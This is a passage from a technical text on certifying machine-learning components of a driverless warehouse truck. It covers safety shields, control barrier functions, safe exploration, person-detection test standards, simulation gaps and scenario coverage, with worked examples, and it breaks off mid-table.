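The penalty was essential. In a pendulum-balancing task, some controllers trained without it. The backup replaced each of their bad actions with its own, and they learned only from the replacement. These controllers later proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs, while the penalised ones never did. An accident-free record with a safeguard in place is therefore poor evidence that the learned part has become safe.

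Retraining can also be fast. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after the backup was ready to return control. Nobody can test a retrained version that starts work that soon, so the proof has to cover it in advance.

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, tested the idea on a real four-legged robot that kept learning as it walked. A controller trained in simulation did not keep the robot within its safety limits, even when the controller kept learning on the robot. With a physics-based backup, the robot stayed within those limits, even when the researchers kicked it or dropped loads of about 4 pounds on its back. They drew these conclusions from plots and videos, which are weaker evidence than a failure rate.

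Mao and colleagues also simulated rough ground with unexpected ice. Neural Simplex collided with an obstacle, and another design with a backup fell over. They argue that such backups become unreliable when their model of the physics no longer matches the ground. Their own backup updates its model from the latest sensor readings and assumes only that the remaining error stays within a bound. It completed the course in 55.5 seconds alone and in 45.3 seconds with the learned controller.

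A backup for the truck would have the same weakness on a polished floor, unless its monitor uses the braking figure from the test stop at the start of each shift.

A cautious backup also restricts the learned controller, because the backup can recover from fewer states. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) therefore give a mobile robot several backups and switch between them as conditions change. Their design stayed safe when they injected faults.

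### Shields that replace forbidden actions

A *shield* checks each proposed action and replaces only the forbidden ones. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes one for robot arms near people. Before each short movement, the shield calculates the arm's path through that movement and a complete stop after it, and everywhere the person could reach in the same time. If the two do not overlap, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the stop that most recently passed the check. A truck with such a shield would drive on for another tenth of a second only if it could still brake before reaching anyone.

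Recent experiments show how much a shield's results depend on what it has to avoid. *CarryOn* (2026) tested a real robot that had learned to move a carrot and then faced an obstacle that was not in its training. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) added a shield to a model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *EvoPlan* (2026) simulated a robot moving among people.

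| Experiment | Measure | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CarryOn* | Tasks completed without contact | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* | Runs with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| *EvoPlan* | Runs in which the robot hit someone ahead of it | 13.1% | 2.4% |
| *EvoPlan* | Runs in which a person crossed its path and they collided | 24.7% | 16.2% |

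Stopping prevents a collision with someone ahead, but when a person comes from the side or from behind, the shield has to predict where they will go. If a picker steps out from between two racks one metre in front of the truck, no safe action is left unless the truck is already moving slowly. A shield that proves safety therefore has to assume that someone may be behind any rack.

Shields can also intervene often. *X-Safe* (2026) compared two shields on a robot arm. One intervened in 54.2% of time steps because it slowed the arm well before any danger. The other waited until a collision was imminent and intervened in 22.5%. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shielded robot can get stuck and never finish its task. In the experiment with moving hazards, though, the completion rate barely changed, from 62.9% without the shield to 61.4% with it.

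### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* limits the learned part gradually as the danger grows. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the machine's state that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit, and then require every action to satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

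For the truck, $h$ can be the spare stopping distance. If a person stands $d$ metres ahead, then, counting the braking delay $t$ as extra distance,

$$h = d - vt - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With $u$ as the truck's acceleration, the rule becomes

$$u \le \frac{\gamma h - v}{t + v/a}$$

The truck in this example travels at 2 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, braking of 1 metre per second squared and a $\gamma$ of 1 per second. When the person is 6 metres away, the truck may still accelerate at up to 0.4 metres per second squared. At 4 metres it must brake at 0.4 metres per second squared or more, and at the 3-metre limit at 0.8 or more. The brakes can always do this, because $v/(t+v/a)$ is always less than $a$. The planner may request any acceleration, and the filter reduces any request above the permitted value to that value.

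Three metres is enough only if the person stands still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites the walking speed that the standard ISO 13855 sets for such calculations, 1.6 metres per second, and calls for using the longest measured stopping time. The truck needs 2.5 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it covers 4 metres in that time, so the required distance rises from 3 metres to 7. Industrial robots already have to meet such a rule. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 moved the formula for separation distance into a binding annex.

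*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) applies a control barrier function to a robot arm. The standard safety filter assumes that a person keeps approaching at a constant speed. The barrier uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between them and the arm during a stop, and lets the arm swerve slightly. In 15,000 simulated seconds, the arm completed 41 laps of its task with the standard filter. With the barrier it completed 789, but missed about 7% of its target points.

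In tests with a real person, the arm was sometimes closer than the minimum distance and still moving towards them. The person had moved faster than predicted, and the motors could not reverse the arm at once. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the 25-centimetre safety buffer, but a bigger buffer would lose some of the extra laps.

In *VertexCBF* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately stepped into the path of a mobile robot in ten trials, and the robot avoided them every time. But by the zero-failure formula, ten trials without a collision cannot rule out a collision rate of 25%. In one scenario the barrier value fell slightly below zero, which the proof rules out only for an ideal robot. The real robot had slipping tyres and delayed perception.

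*CBF-RL* (2025) likewise reports that noisy measurements make such filters hard to use on real robots. It proposes training the controller to behave safely by itself, so it relies less on a filter. That may produce a better controller, but it gives up the filter's main advantage for an assessor, because each new version of the controller would need its own evidence.

### Safe exploration

A planner may also learn by trying different settings, such as its cruising speed below the limiter's maximum. *Safe exploration* restricts which settings it may try. The most popular approach dates from 2015, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), and the best-known method is SafeOpt. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives a prediction $\mu(\theta)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\theta)$ for each setting $\theta$. If the truck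 must keep a margin of at least 1 metre between its stopping distance and its detection range, it may try only settings for which

$$\mu(\theta) - \beta\sigma(\theta) \ge 1$$

where $\beta$ determines how cautious the method is. Each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar settings, so the set of permitted settings grows. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) brought the method to robot tuning, with a proof that it eventually explores all the safe settings it can reach. It needs a safe setting to start from, and *GoSafe* (2021) points out that it finds the best setting only in the region connected to that start.

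The guarantee depends on choosing $\beta$ correctly, which requires a limit on how irregular the unknown relationship can be. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers cannot currently derive this limit from what they normally know about a machine, so nobody can ensure that such methods are safe in practice. Wrong limits led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments.

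A successor called LoSBO, from *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), uses two numbers that engineers have a better chance of knowing, the largest measurement error and the fastest rate at which the result can change with the setting. Suppose the truck measures a margin of 1.9 metres at 1.6 metres per second, with an error of at most 0.1. Up to 2 metres per second, its stopping distance grows by at most $t + v/a$, or 2.5 metres for each extra metre per second. It can therefore safely try a speed up to

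$$\frac{1.9 - 0.1 - 1}{2.5} = 0.32$$

metres per second higher. On the polished floor the rate could reach 3.8 instead of 2.5, and the calculation would no longer be valid.

### Checking each network before it starts work

A manufacturer can also use software to check every new network and activate only those that pass. Such checks work only for small networks, so Corsi, Kim and Fox divide the controller in two (*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, 2026). A large model interprets images and instructions and sends a short list of numbers to a small network. The small network also receives distance readings from a laser sensor, and it alone chooses the robot's movements.

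The software checks the small network for every combination of sensor readings and every list of numbers that the large model could send. The manufacturer can therefore retrain the large model as often as it likes without repeating the proof, as long as the small network stays frozen.

For an indoor robot, the software certified 78.9% of the possible inputs in about 25 minutes, and a shield covered the rest. The certificate is statistical and allows up to 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe. In simulation, the shielded robot had no violations, but its success rate fell from 73.1% to 71.3% with one large model and from 80.1% to 68.2% with another. On a real robot, Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 runs with the shield on, and a collision rate of 27.8% with it off. The shield was active in 7.8% of steps, and the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs with or without it.

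A 25-minute check fits easily into a night, but one computer would need almost 17 hours to check forty trucks with different networks. The truck's planner may not need this check. If the planner stores what it learns as a list of preferred aisles and speeds, a short conventional program can compare every entry with the approved map and keep the old list if any entry fails.

### A person the detector has missed

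All these proofs start from a measured distance, so they do not cover a person the sensors have not detected. Suppose a picker in a dark padded coat stands in a dim aisle, and the detector notices them only at 2.8 metres. Until then, the nearest obstacle included in the barrier function is a wall 20 metres away, so the calculated spare distance is 17 metres and the truck continues at 2 metres per second. Once the picker is detected, the spare distance is minus 20 centimetres. The proof is correct, but it applies only to a truck that starts with $h$ above zero, and $h$ was already negative when the detector found this picker.

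The experiments have the same dependence on accurate perception. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state of the machine, and Corsi and colleagues' guarantee holds only while the sensors are calibrated. Perception also takes time. In *CarryOn*, perception took 171 milliseconds per call and the safety filter took 21. A truck moving at 2 metres per second travels 34 centimetres in 171 milliseconds.

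This objection only slightly weakens the case for a learning planner, because the planner does not measure the distance to people. But it defeats the case for a detector that learns in service, because each update could change the measurement the proof relies on.

Nobody knows how to prove the detector itself correct, though such a proof would solve the problem. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. An engineer can write "less than 3 metres" as a formula, but not "an image with a kneeling person in it". A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can help, but it does not prove the detector correct. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating proofs on parts whose correctness engineers can specify and using a Simplex layer to constrain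 the rest.

### Independent sensing and its costs

The best answer to the objection is a second sensor system that does not learn. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a design for self-driving cars in which a conventional program groups laser measurements into obstacles. The geometry guarantees that it detects any obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

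$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. The guaranteed range then determines the highest safe speed. On a truck with this system, a kneeling picker would have a shorter guaranteed range than a standing one, so the kneeling picker would set the speed.

Bansal and colleagues made a simulated car's learned driving system miss an obstacle in its lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without a safety layer and in none with one. They then put the obstacle in the next lane, where it was harmless. The car finished all ten runs with the learned system alone, but only one with the original safety layer, because it kept braking for the obstacle. It finished seven with a newer version of the layer, which uses the learned system's lane detection to ignore harmless obstacles.

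Under the proof, the safety layer may use a learned output only if that output comes from a part that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the truck's safety layer and its person detector both used the same processed camera image, one fault could disable both. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not cover a picker walking towards the truck.

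To allow for a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the truck, with its guaranteed range of 4 metres, must lower its top speed to about 1.2 metres per second, even before any allowance for measurement error. A 60-metre aisle then takes 50 seconds instead of 30. To keep its old speed, the truck would need 7 metres of clear, visible space ahead, which few warehouses have at every corner.

The manufacturer also has to pay for a scanner on every truck and for its assessment, and the warehouse loses working time to needless stops. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied the trade-off between stops and robot speed in two working factories. A large protective zone around a robot lets it move fast but is often triggered by passers-by, while a small zone causes fewer stops but forces the robot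 to slow down.

A learned camera system recorded where people walked and proposed a better zone, while a conventional laser scanner still provided the protection. In one cell, the proposed safety distance fell from 1.74 metres to 1.44, and productivity across both cells rose by 9% on average. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal, so a camera error could lead to a bad suggestion but could not disable the scanner. The companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. Even so, they were reluctant to change a safety concept that had passed its acceptance test, because any change meant a new risk assessment.

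### Which part of the truck could learn at work

On this evidence, the planner could be allowed to learn in service, provided it could not alter the speed limiter, the approved map or a conventional scanner. The map would have to exclude ramps, slippery floors and blind corners where the braking calculation fails. The manufacturer would still have to test the scanner on dark coats, which may reflect little of its light, but those results would stay valid however often the planner changed.

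The detector should not learn in service while people depend on it to stop the truck. Its manufacturer can still improve it through batch updates and test each one. If the scanner can protect everyone without the detector, the detector could learn in service too, provided it can only slow the truck earlier and more gently than the scanner would and can never overrule a stop.

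## Scenario tests and repeatable measurements

Nobody knows how to prove the person detector correct, so its manufacturer has to test each new version by putting people or dummies in front of the truck and checking whether it stops. Few pickers wear dark coats in a dim aisle on any given day, so waiting for such situations to come up in ordinary work could take months, but a tester can arrange one in an afternoon. A *scenario* is a described sequence of events, such as a picker crossing the aisle 5 metres ahead, with parameters that the tester can vary and repeat.

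Staged tests do not directly give the failure rate on site. Suppose a detector misses 40 people in 1,000 tests in dim light and one person in 1,000 tests in good light. The combined miss rate is about 2%, but if only 5% of encounters on site happen in dim light, the miss rate on site would be about 0.3%. The manufacturer can make this correction only if it knows how common each condition is, and it usually doesn't know this for the rarest conditions.

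### From hazards to a list of tests

The manufacturer derives scenarios from the hazards in its risk assessment. For the hazard "the truck hits someone it detected too late", a picker might step out from behind a rack, kneel at the bottom shelf or walk round a tall stack of pallets. Each scenario has parameters such as light, clothing and speed, whose ranges come from the operating envelope. The tester picks values that are typical of an ordinary shift, at the limits of the envelope, rare but permitted, or the result of foreseeable misuse, such as overloaded forks, and includes some of each.

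Driverless-car engineers use a more formal version of this method. Under ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), they first decide what the tests must show. They then describe the relevant situations and look for *risk factors*, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. From these they derive specific tests, assign each to a suitable platform such as a simulator, run them and evaluate the results.

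The basic list of motorway scenarios is short. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes the standard's traffic catalogue, which combines three road sections, two manoeuvres by the car under test and four movements by a nearby vehicle into 24 scenarios, and adds eight for motorcycles. A warehouse list could similarly combine three places (aisle, rack end, loading bay), three truck movements (straight on, turning, reversing) and four things a person might do into 36 scenarios.

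The list of scenarios grows very quickly once their details vary. *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) took one of the standard's examples, with five cars and a merge across four lanes, and could not enumerate all its variations.

The road method needs two additions before it fits the truck. It leaves out misuse, which machinery law requires the manufacturer to consider. Its search for risk factors is also deliberately limited to general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and excludes the weaknesses of particular machine-learning models. This is reasonable, because a regulator can then use the same scenarios for different vehicles, and ISO leaves the specific weaknesses to a separate analysis of the system. For the truck, the road method would produce a scenario with a person hidden from the camera by a steel rack, but not one with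 a person in a coat that was missing from the training images. The manufacturer has to derive the coat scenario from gaps in the detector's training data and from people the detector has missed before.

### A person steps out from behind a rack

In this scenario the truck drives towards the end of a rack, and a dummy on a rail comes out from behind it at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. In the hardest case the truck is supposed to handle, the dummy appears 1 metre ahead. At 2 metres per second the truck needs 3 metres to stop, so even a perfect detector could not prevent a collision. The speed limiter therefore has to keep the truck below that speed at rack ends. At 0.8 metres per second the truck needs 72 centimetres to stop, or 93 on a polished floor, if the detector takes 0.3 seconds to report the dummy and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to engage.

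| Parameter | Ordinary | At the limit | Rare or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the dummy appears | 3 m | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| Light | 300 lux | 50 lux | Low sun in the camera |
| Clothing | High-visibility vest | Dark padded coat | Dark coat, with a large box hiding the chest |
| Posture | Upright | Bending | Crawling after a dropped item |
| Load | 500 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg |
| Floor | Dry concrete | Polished | Wet |

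At half a metre the truck cannot stop in time. It hits the dummy at about 0.66 metres per second on dry concrete, so the manufacturer has to show that contact at that speed does no harm, or put a barrier at the end of the rack.

The table allows 729 combinations. Ten runs of each, at three minutes a run, would take more than 360 hours. A common shortcut is to choose combinations so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, and 15 are enough for that. But those 15 tests can include at most 300 of the 540 possible sets of three values, so there may be no test of a person in a dark coat bending in dim light. The tester should add by hand the combinations that the engineers worry about most.

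The dummy should halt in front of the truck, and a pass should require both that the truck stops without contact and that the detector reports the dummy within 0.3 seconds. If the dummy kept walking and the only requirement were no contact, a truck with no brakes could pass. For example, if the dummy appears 2 metres ahead, it walks 80 centimetres to reach the truck's path and another 1.2 metres to cross it. It is clear after 1.25 seconds, when the truck has moved only 1 metre.

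Timing the detector also gives more information than counting contacts. On the polished floor, a run in which the detector took 0.37 seconds would end about a centimetre short of the dummy, but a record of contacts alone would show only a success. Ruling out a 5% failure rate for one combination takes 59 successes in a row, so it makes sense to run most combinations a few times and save the long series for those with the smallest margins.

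### The German test for person detection

The closest published test for the truck's detector is in DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (GS-BAU-71, 2026). It took effect on 1 February 2026 and covers visual systems that distinguish people from objects by shape, on machines such as those used in construction or farming. The machine stands still on flat ground, in light between 50 and 80,000 lux (roughly from a dim corridor to bright sunshine), with no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. For each test, the tester covers the sensor and then uncovers it, so the target appears suddenly.

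| Target | Positions | Variations | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1.5–1.9 m tall in everyday clothes, in full view | At least 20 | With and without a high-visibility vest and helmet; facing the sensor, side-on or back turned; standing or, except at the nearest positions, kneeling | Detection and a warning in every test |
| The same person with about a third of the body hidden | At least 10 | With and without vest and helmet; standing in three directions; upright and horizontal coverings | Detection and a warning in every test |
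| Cylinder 40–50 cm across and 80–100 cm high | At least 10 | With and without the colour of a high-visibility vest | No detection as a person and no warning in any test |

The farthest positions are at least 10 metres from the sensor, beyond the 7 metres the truck needs when someone walks towards it. The cylinder exposes a detector that has learned to find vests instead of people. Testers also make spot checks in artificial light, with different vest colours and with the sensor mounted high or low.

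GS-BAU-71 requires success in every test but does not require testers to repeat any combination. Read literally, it requires a minimum of 86 tests with a person in full view and about 60 with a person partly hidden. Even if those 146 tests were a random sample of real encounters, a perfect result would show only that the detector misses fewer than about 1 person in 50. With 100,000 encounters a year, the truck could still miss a person up to 2,000 times a year.

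The timing check is also weak. DGUV Test limits detection time to 300 milliseconds, but the tester can take this figure from the manufacturer's documents and need only confirm there is no noticeable delay. A tester could easily overlook an extra 200 milliseconds, in which the truck travels 40 centimetres at full speed. Because the machine stands still during the test, the result doesn't show whether it would have stopped.

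GS-BAU-71 does not mention machine learning, although a learned detector clearly fits its definition. DGUV Test's related *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems* (GS-BAU-70, 2026) suggests the 2021 principles on AI as a possible basis when a system's AI needs assessment, but the 2021 principles contain no test procedure. GS-BAU-70 also lets the testing body decide the detection rates and the number of repetitions.

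Under GS-BAU-71, if a manufacturer modifies individual assemblies of a product that has already passed, the testers carry out a *difference test*, which covers only what has changed since the first test. This works well for a new bracket or cable, but retraining a network may change every parameter, so the difference test should then cover the whole test programme. GS-BAU-71 does at least require the active software version to be identifiable, so an assessor can tell that something has changed.

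The truck could not get a certificate under these rules in any case. DGUV Test sorts assistance systems into five classes by how far they intervene, and GS-BAU-70 excludes the highest class, fully automated systems, including driverless driving. Most of the systems it covers only support a human operator, who stays fully responsible. An assessor can still use the positions and postures as a minimum and add a moving truck, winter coats, timed measurements and repetitions.

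### Why average accuracy misleads

Developers usually report how often a model is right per image, but what matters to a picker is whether the truck notices them at all. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out how the two are connected. The example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss the sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The camera delivers 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the model finds it in at least six. If the model misses the sign in each image independently with probability $p$, the chance that the system fails is

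$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

If the model misses one image in ten ($p$ = 10%), this comes to about 5 failures in 100,000 operations, which is well within the limit. The system would reach the limit at a $p$ of about 12.4%.

But successive images of the same sign are not independent. Pai acknowledges this and uses the formula only to set a requirement, not to verify that a model meets it. Suppose one sign in ten is wet and shiny, and the model misses these signs in all 12 images but never misses any other sign. It still misses 10% of images, but the system fails in one operation out of ten, 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts.

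The requirement also depends on the scenario. At the end of the rack, the truck has time to capture only three images. If it stops when at least two of them show a person, a model that misses 10% of images fails in about 3% of encounters, even if the misses are independent. To fail in only 1 encounter in 1,000, it could miss at most 1.8% of images.

Some errors do no harm. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car that fails to detect a vehicle in the next lane, or mistakes it for a pedestrian, without any decisive effect on how it drives. Measurements should therefore cover the whole truck:

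| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Missed people | Encounters in which the truck did not brake in time, divided by all encounters |
| Detection distance | The distance from which the detector reports the person without interruption; give the shortest as well as the average |
| Time to stop | From the moment the person comes into view until the truck stands still |
| False stops | Stops with nobody in the way, per hour of driving |
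| Worst condition | All of the above for whichever clothing, posture, light or place gives the poorest result |

A safety report should include false stops because staff are tempted to disable the detector on a truck that keeps stopping for no reason. DGUV Test likewise warns that incorrect warnings can make users lose trust in an assistance system.

The last row often changes the verdict. If a detector misses 10 people in 1,000 encounters, its miss rate is 1%. But suppose 50 of those encounters were with people in dark coats in dim light, and eight of the misses were among them. The miss rate for that group is 16%, and the group may be the entire night shift. Results for small groups need careful interpretation, though, because even 50 encounters without a miss cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly 6%.

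### Making a result repeatable

A test report is useful only if somebody else could run the same test on the same model, so the first step is to identify the model exactly. DGUV Test's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026) is a German test programme for the Machinery Regulation's rules on protection against corruption. Testers following it register software by its fingerprint and check that the product can supply its software version and configuration in a form people can read.

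Test results depend on the configuration as well as the model. A detector typically gives each possible person a score and reports those above a threshold. Raising the threshold causes fewer false stops but more missed people, even with the same model file. The test report should record the threshold, the camera's exposure and height, the lighting, the floor, and the dummy and its clothes.

The manufacturer also has to test the version that runs on the truck. A participant in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several automated driving companies, noted that a model may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for a vehicle's smaller computer. A fingerprint of the file from the training computer would then identify the wrong model.

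The images and scenario settings for the final test should be sealed: someone other than the developers keeps them and publishes their digital fingerprint in advance. Otherwise a manufacturer could drop an unfavourable recording after seeing the results. Repeated runs show how much the result varies when the version stays the same. If five runs of one version give detection distances between 3.8 and 4.2 metres, with an average of 4, a single result of 4.1 metres from a new version does not show an improvement.

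A second laboratory that repeats a test can find conditions that nobody thought to write down. It might follow the report exactly and measure 3.4 metres instead of 4. The reason may be, for instance, that its floor is darker, so a dark coat stands out less. The manufacturer then has a new row to add to the operating envelope. Such repeats are probably uncommon, since DGUV Test lets testing bodies accept another body's evidence after a plausibility check. An exact repeat of a GS-BAU-71 test would also be difficult, because the detailed test lists are internal and the testing body decides the details of the set-up.

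### Simulation compared with physical tests

A simulator could run all 729 combinations at the rack end overnight without endangering anyone, but how far an assessor can trust the results is much less clear.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car round indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the same drives in simulation. They tried two intermediate methods as well. In one, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the real car's sensor data. One driving system steered directly from camera images, and the other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. The figures are runs that ended in a collision or off the track:

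| System and course | Physical test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator was wrong in both directions, and it was completely wrong about the camera system. On an easier course, all the methods predicted no failures, so a manufacturer that compared them only there would have concluded that its simulator was excellent.

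The main cause was perception. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both physically and in simulation. The simulated car's movements were also inexact, and its braking distance was 12% too short. For a truck that needs 3 metres to stop, that error would be 36 centimetres.

Mixed reality looks promising for testing the truck, which could drive down an empty aisle and brake for a virtual picker. But the experiment consisted of only a few runs with one small car and simple obstacles. The manufacturer would still have to show that a virtual dark coat in dim light is as hard to detect as a real one.

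Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a camera-steered mobile robot with patches of noise that they had designed to mislead it. They chose 60 patterns, half of which had driven the robot off course in simulation, and ran each one once on the physical robot and twice in the simulator. That gave 120 comparisons:

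| | Physical robot failed | Physical robot was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicted failure | 58 | 3 |
| Simulator predicted safety | 28 | 31 |

The simulator's predictions of failure were right 95% of the time, but nearly half of its predictions of safety were wrong. The figures may be better under ordinary conditions, since these patterns came from a search for failures. Even so, an assessor has good reason to investigate a detector or send it back if it fails in simulation, but little reason to approve it because it passes.

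*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine if it occurs in all three simulators, which removes false alarms but cannot find a failure that no simulator reproduces. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour among the effects that are costly or difficult to simulate. The truck's detector is most likely to miss someone in those same conditions.

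According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, developers can use simulation during development and physical tests for validation. For the truck, the tester could simulate every combination, then physically test those with the smallest margins and a random sample of the rest. The random sample measures how often the simulator wrongly predicts safety. If about 60 combinations chosen at random from the simulator's passes all pass on the warehouse floor too, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the simulator's passes are wrong.

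### Coverage of an incomplete list

Manufacturers like to report that their tests cover 100% of the scenarios. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, define several ways to calculate such a figure for recorded traffic. One uses a set $C$ of scenario types, such as a car cutting in, and a set $L$ of labels, such as "truck nearby". If $N(l,c)$ is the number of recorded scenarios of type $c$ with label $l$, and the engineers want at least $n$ of each, then

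$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{c \in C}\min\bigl(n, N(l,c)\bigr)$$

This was tried on recordings of German motorways, with 10 scenario types, 18 labels and more than 200,000 scenarios. Coverage was 100% for an $n$ of 10, but none of the 10 scenario types was taking place in about 25% of the recorded time. Adding one more type, "no vehicle ahead", would have covered all of that time without any new recordings.

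A high coverage figure can therefore come from a vague list. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two types as broad as "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would cover everything and could still miss important details. The formula also averages, so with 36 scenario types, 12 of them in the loading bay, and 10 labels, the truck's manufacturer could report 96.7% coverage without ever testing a kneeling person in the loading bay. Coverage also does not depend on whether the detector passed.

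Even professionally written lists of test scenarios have gaps. The previous edition of GS-BAU-71, DGUV Test's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung von Personenerkennungssystemen für Erdbaumaschinen* (2023), required tests with a partly hidden person only behind upright coverings such as pillars. The 2026 edition added horizontal coverings, which can hide the legs or the head. A detector could have passed every test in the 2023 edition without being checked on whether it finds a picker behind a low stack of pallets.

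The most useful coverage figure is probably the share of time that no scenario describes, because it points to gaps in the list. The manufacturer can replay a month of warehouse recordings and look at every stretch in which a person was near the truck but no listed scenario was taking place. It can also vary scenarios at random within set limits to search for unknown dangerous ones, an approach ISO describes in an annex. Like the operating envelope, both methods can still miss a condition such as glare if nobody thought to include it.

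### Testing after each change

After a batch update to the detector, the manufacturer should rerun every scenario that involves detecting people. Replaying recordings through the new version takes a few hours. Physical tests take longer, so the manufacturer can focus them on the combinations with the smallest margins, every scenario that an earlier version failed, and reconstructions of near misses that occurred on site.

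Some of the tests should be new to the developers each time. An assessor can publish the types of scenario and the ranges of their parameters, but choose the exact values at random on the day of the test. The manufacturer would then know, for example, that the detector has to find kneeling people in dim light, but not what coats they will wear or how far away they will be. DGUV Test uses this approach on a small scale, randomizing the person's stance at some positions. Hidden recordings should also come from warehouses and people absent from the training data, because a model may have learned what a particular aisle looks like when it is empty. Once developers have seen a hidden case, the assessor should move it to the known tests and replace it.

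The planner needs a different approach because it changes every night. An assessor can build and test planners at the edge of what the learning envelope permits. One might always choose the route past the most rack ends, at the highest speed the limiter allows. Another might send every truck through the same aisle at the start of the shift. If the truck protects people even with these planners, it matters much less which version it has learned on a given night.

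The worst setting is sometimes inside the permitted range rather than at its edge. A truck at 1.5 metres per second may hit someone at a crossing that a faster truck would already have passed and a slower one would not yet have reached. The assessor should therefore also test some settings chosen at random from inside the range. It also helps to run the real learning software on invented journey times that make risky routes look quick. A computer can simulate hundreds of nights this way. The simulator imitates camera images poorly, but that does not matter here because the planner learns only from journey times.

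An assessor can also test the edge of the detector's learning envelope without waiting for a bad update. The envelope allows any new version whose reliable range is at least 4 metres in good light. The tester can add a few lines of software that hold back the detector's reports until the person is exactly 4 metres away, then run the scenarios with this worst permitted detector. At 2 metres per second, the truck stops a metre short of someone standing still, but it fails if the person walks towards it, because it would need 7 metres. Every version within the envelope could therefore pass its range test while the truck remained unsafe, so the manufacturer would have to lower the speed or raise the minimum range before releasing any of them.

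## Experiments on abilities lost through updates

An update that teaches the person detector something new can make it worse at something it already did well. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in neural networks in 1989, and researchers now call it *catastrophic forgetting*. They long studied it mostly in small models, but recent experiments also cover large models that control robots.

### How a detector forgets

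Suppose the truck keeps stopping for sacks of flour on the floor, and the manufacturer retrains the detector to ignore them. A toy detector with two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, is enough to show what can go wrong. It gives each object the score

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where $x_1$ measures how low and rounded the object is and $x_2$ how clearly a head is visible. It reports a person if the score is above 0.5. For a sack, $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0. For a kneeling picker whose head is half hidden, they are 1 and 0.5.

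| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Sack | Kneeling picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
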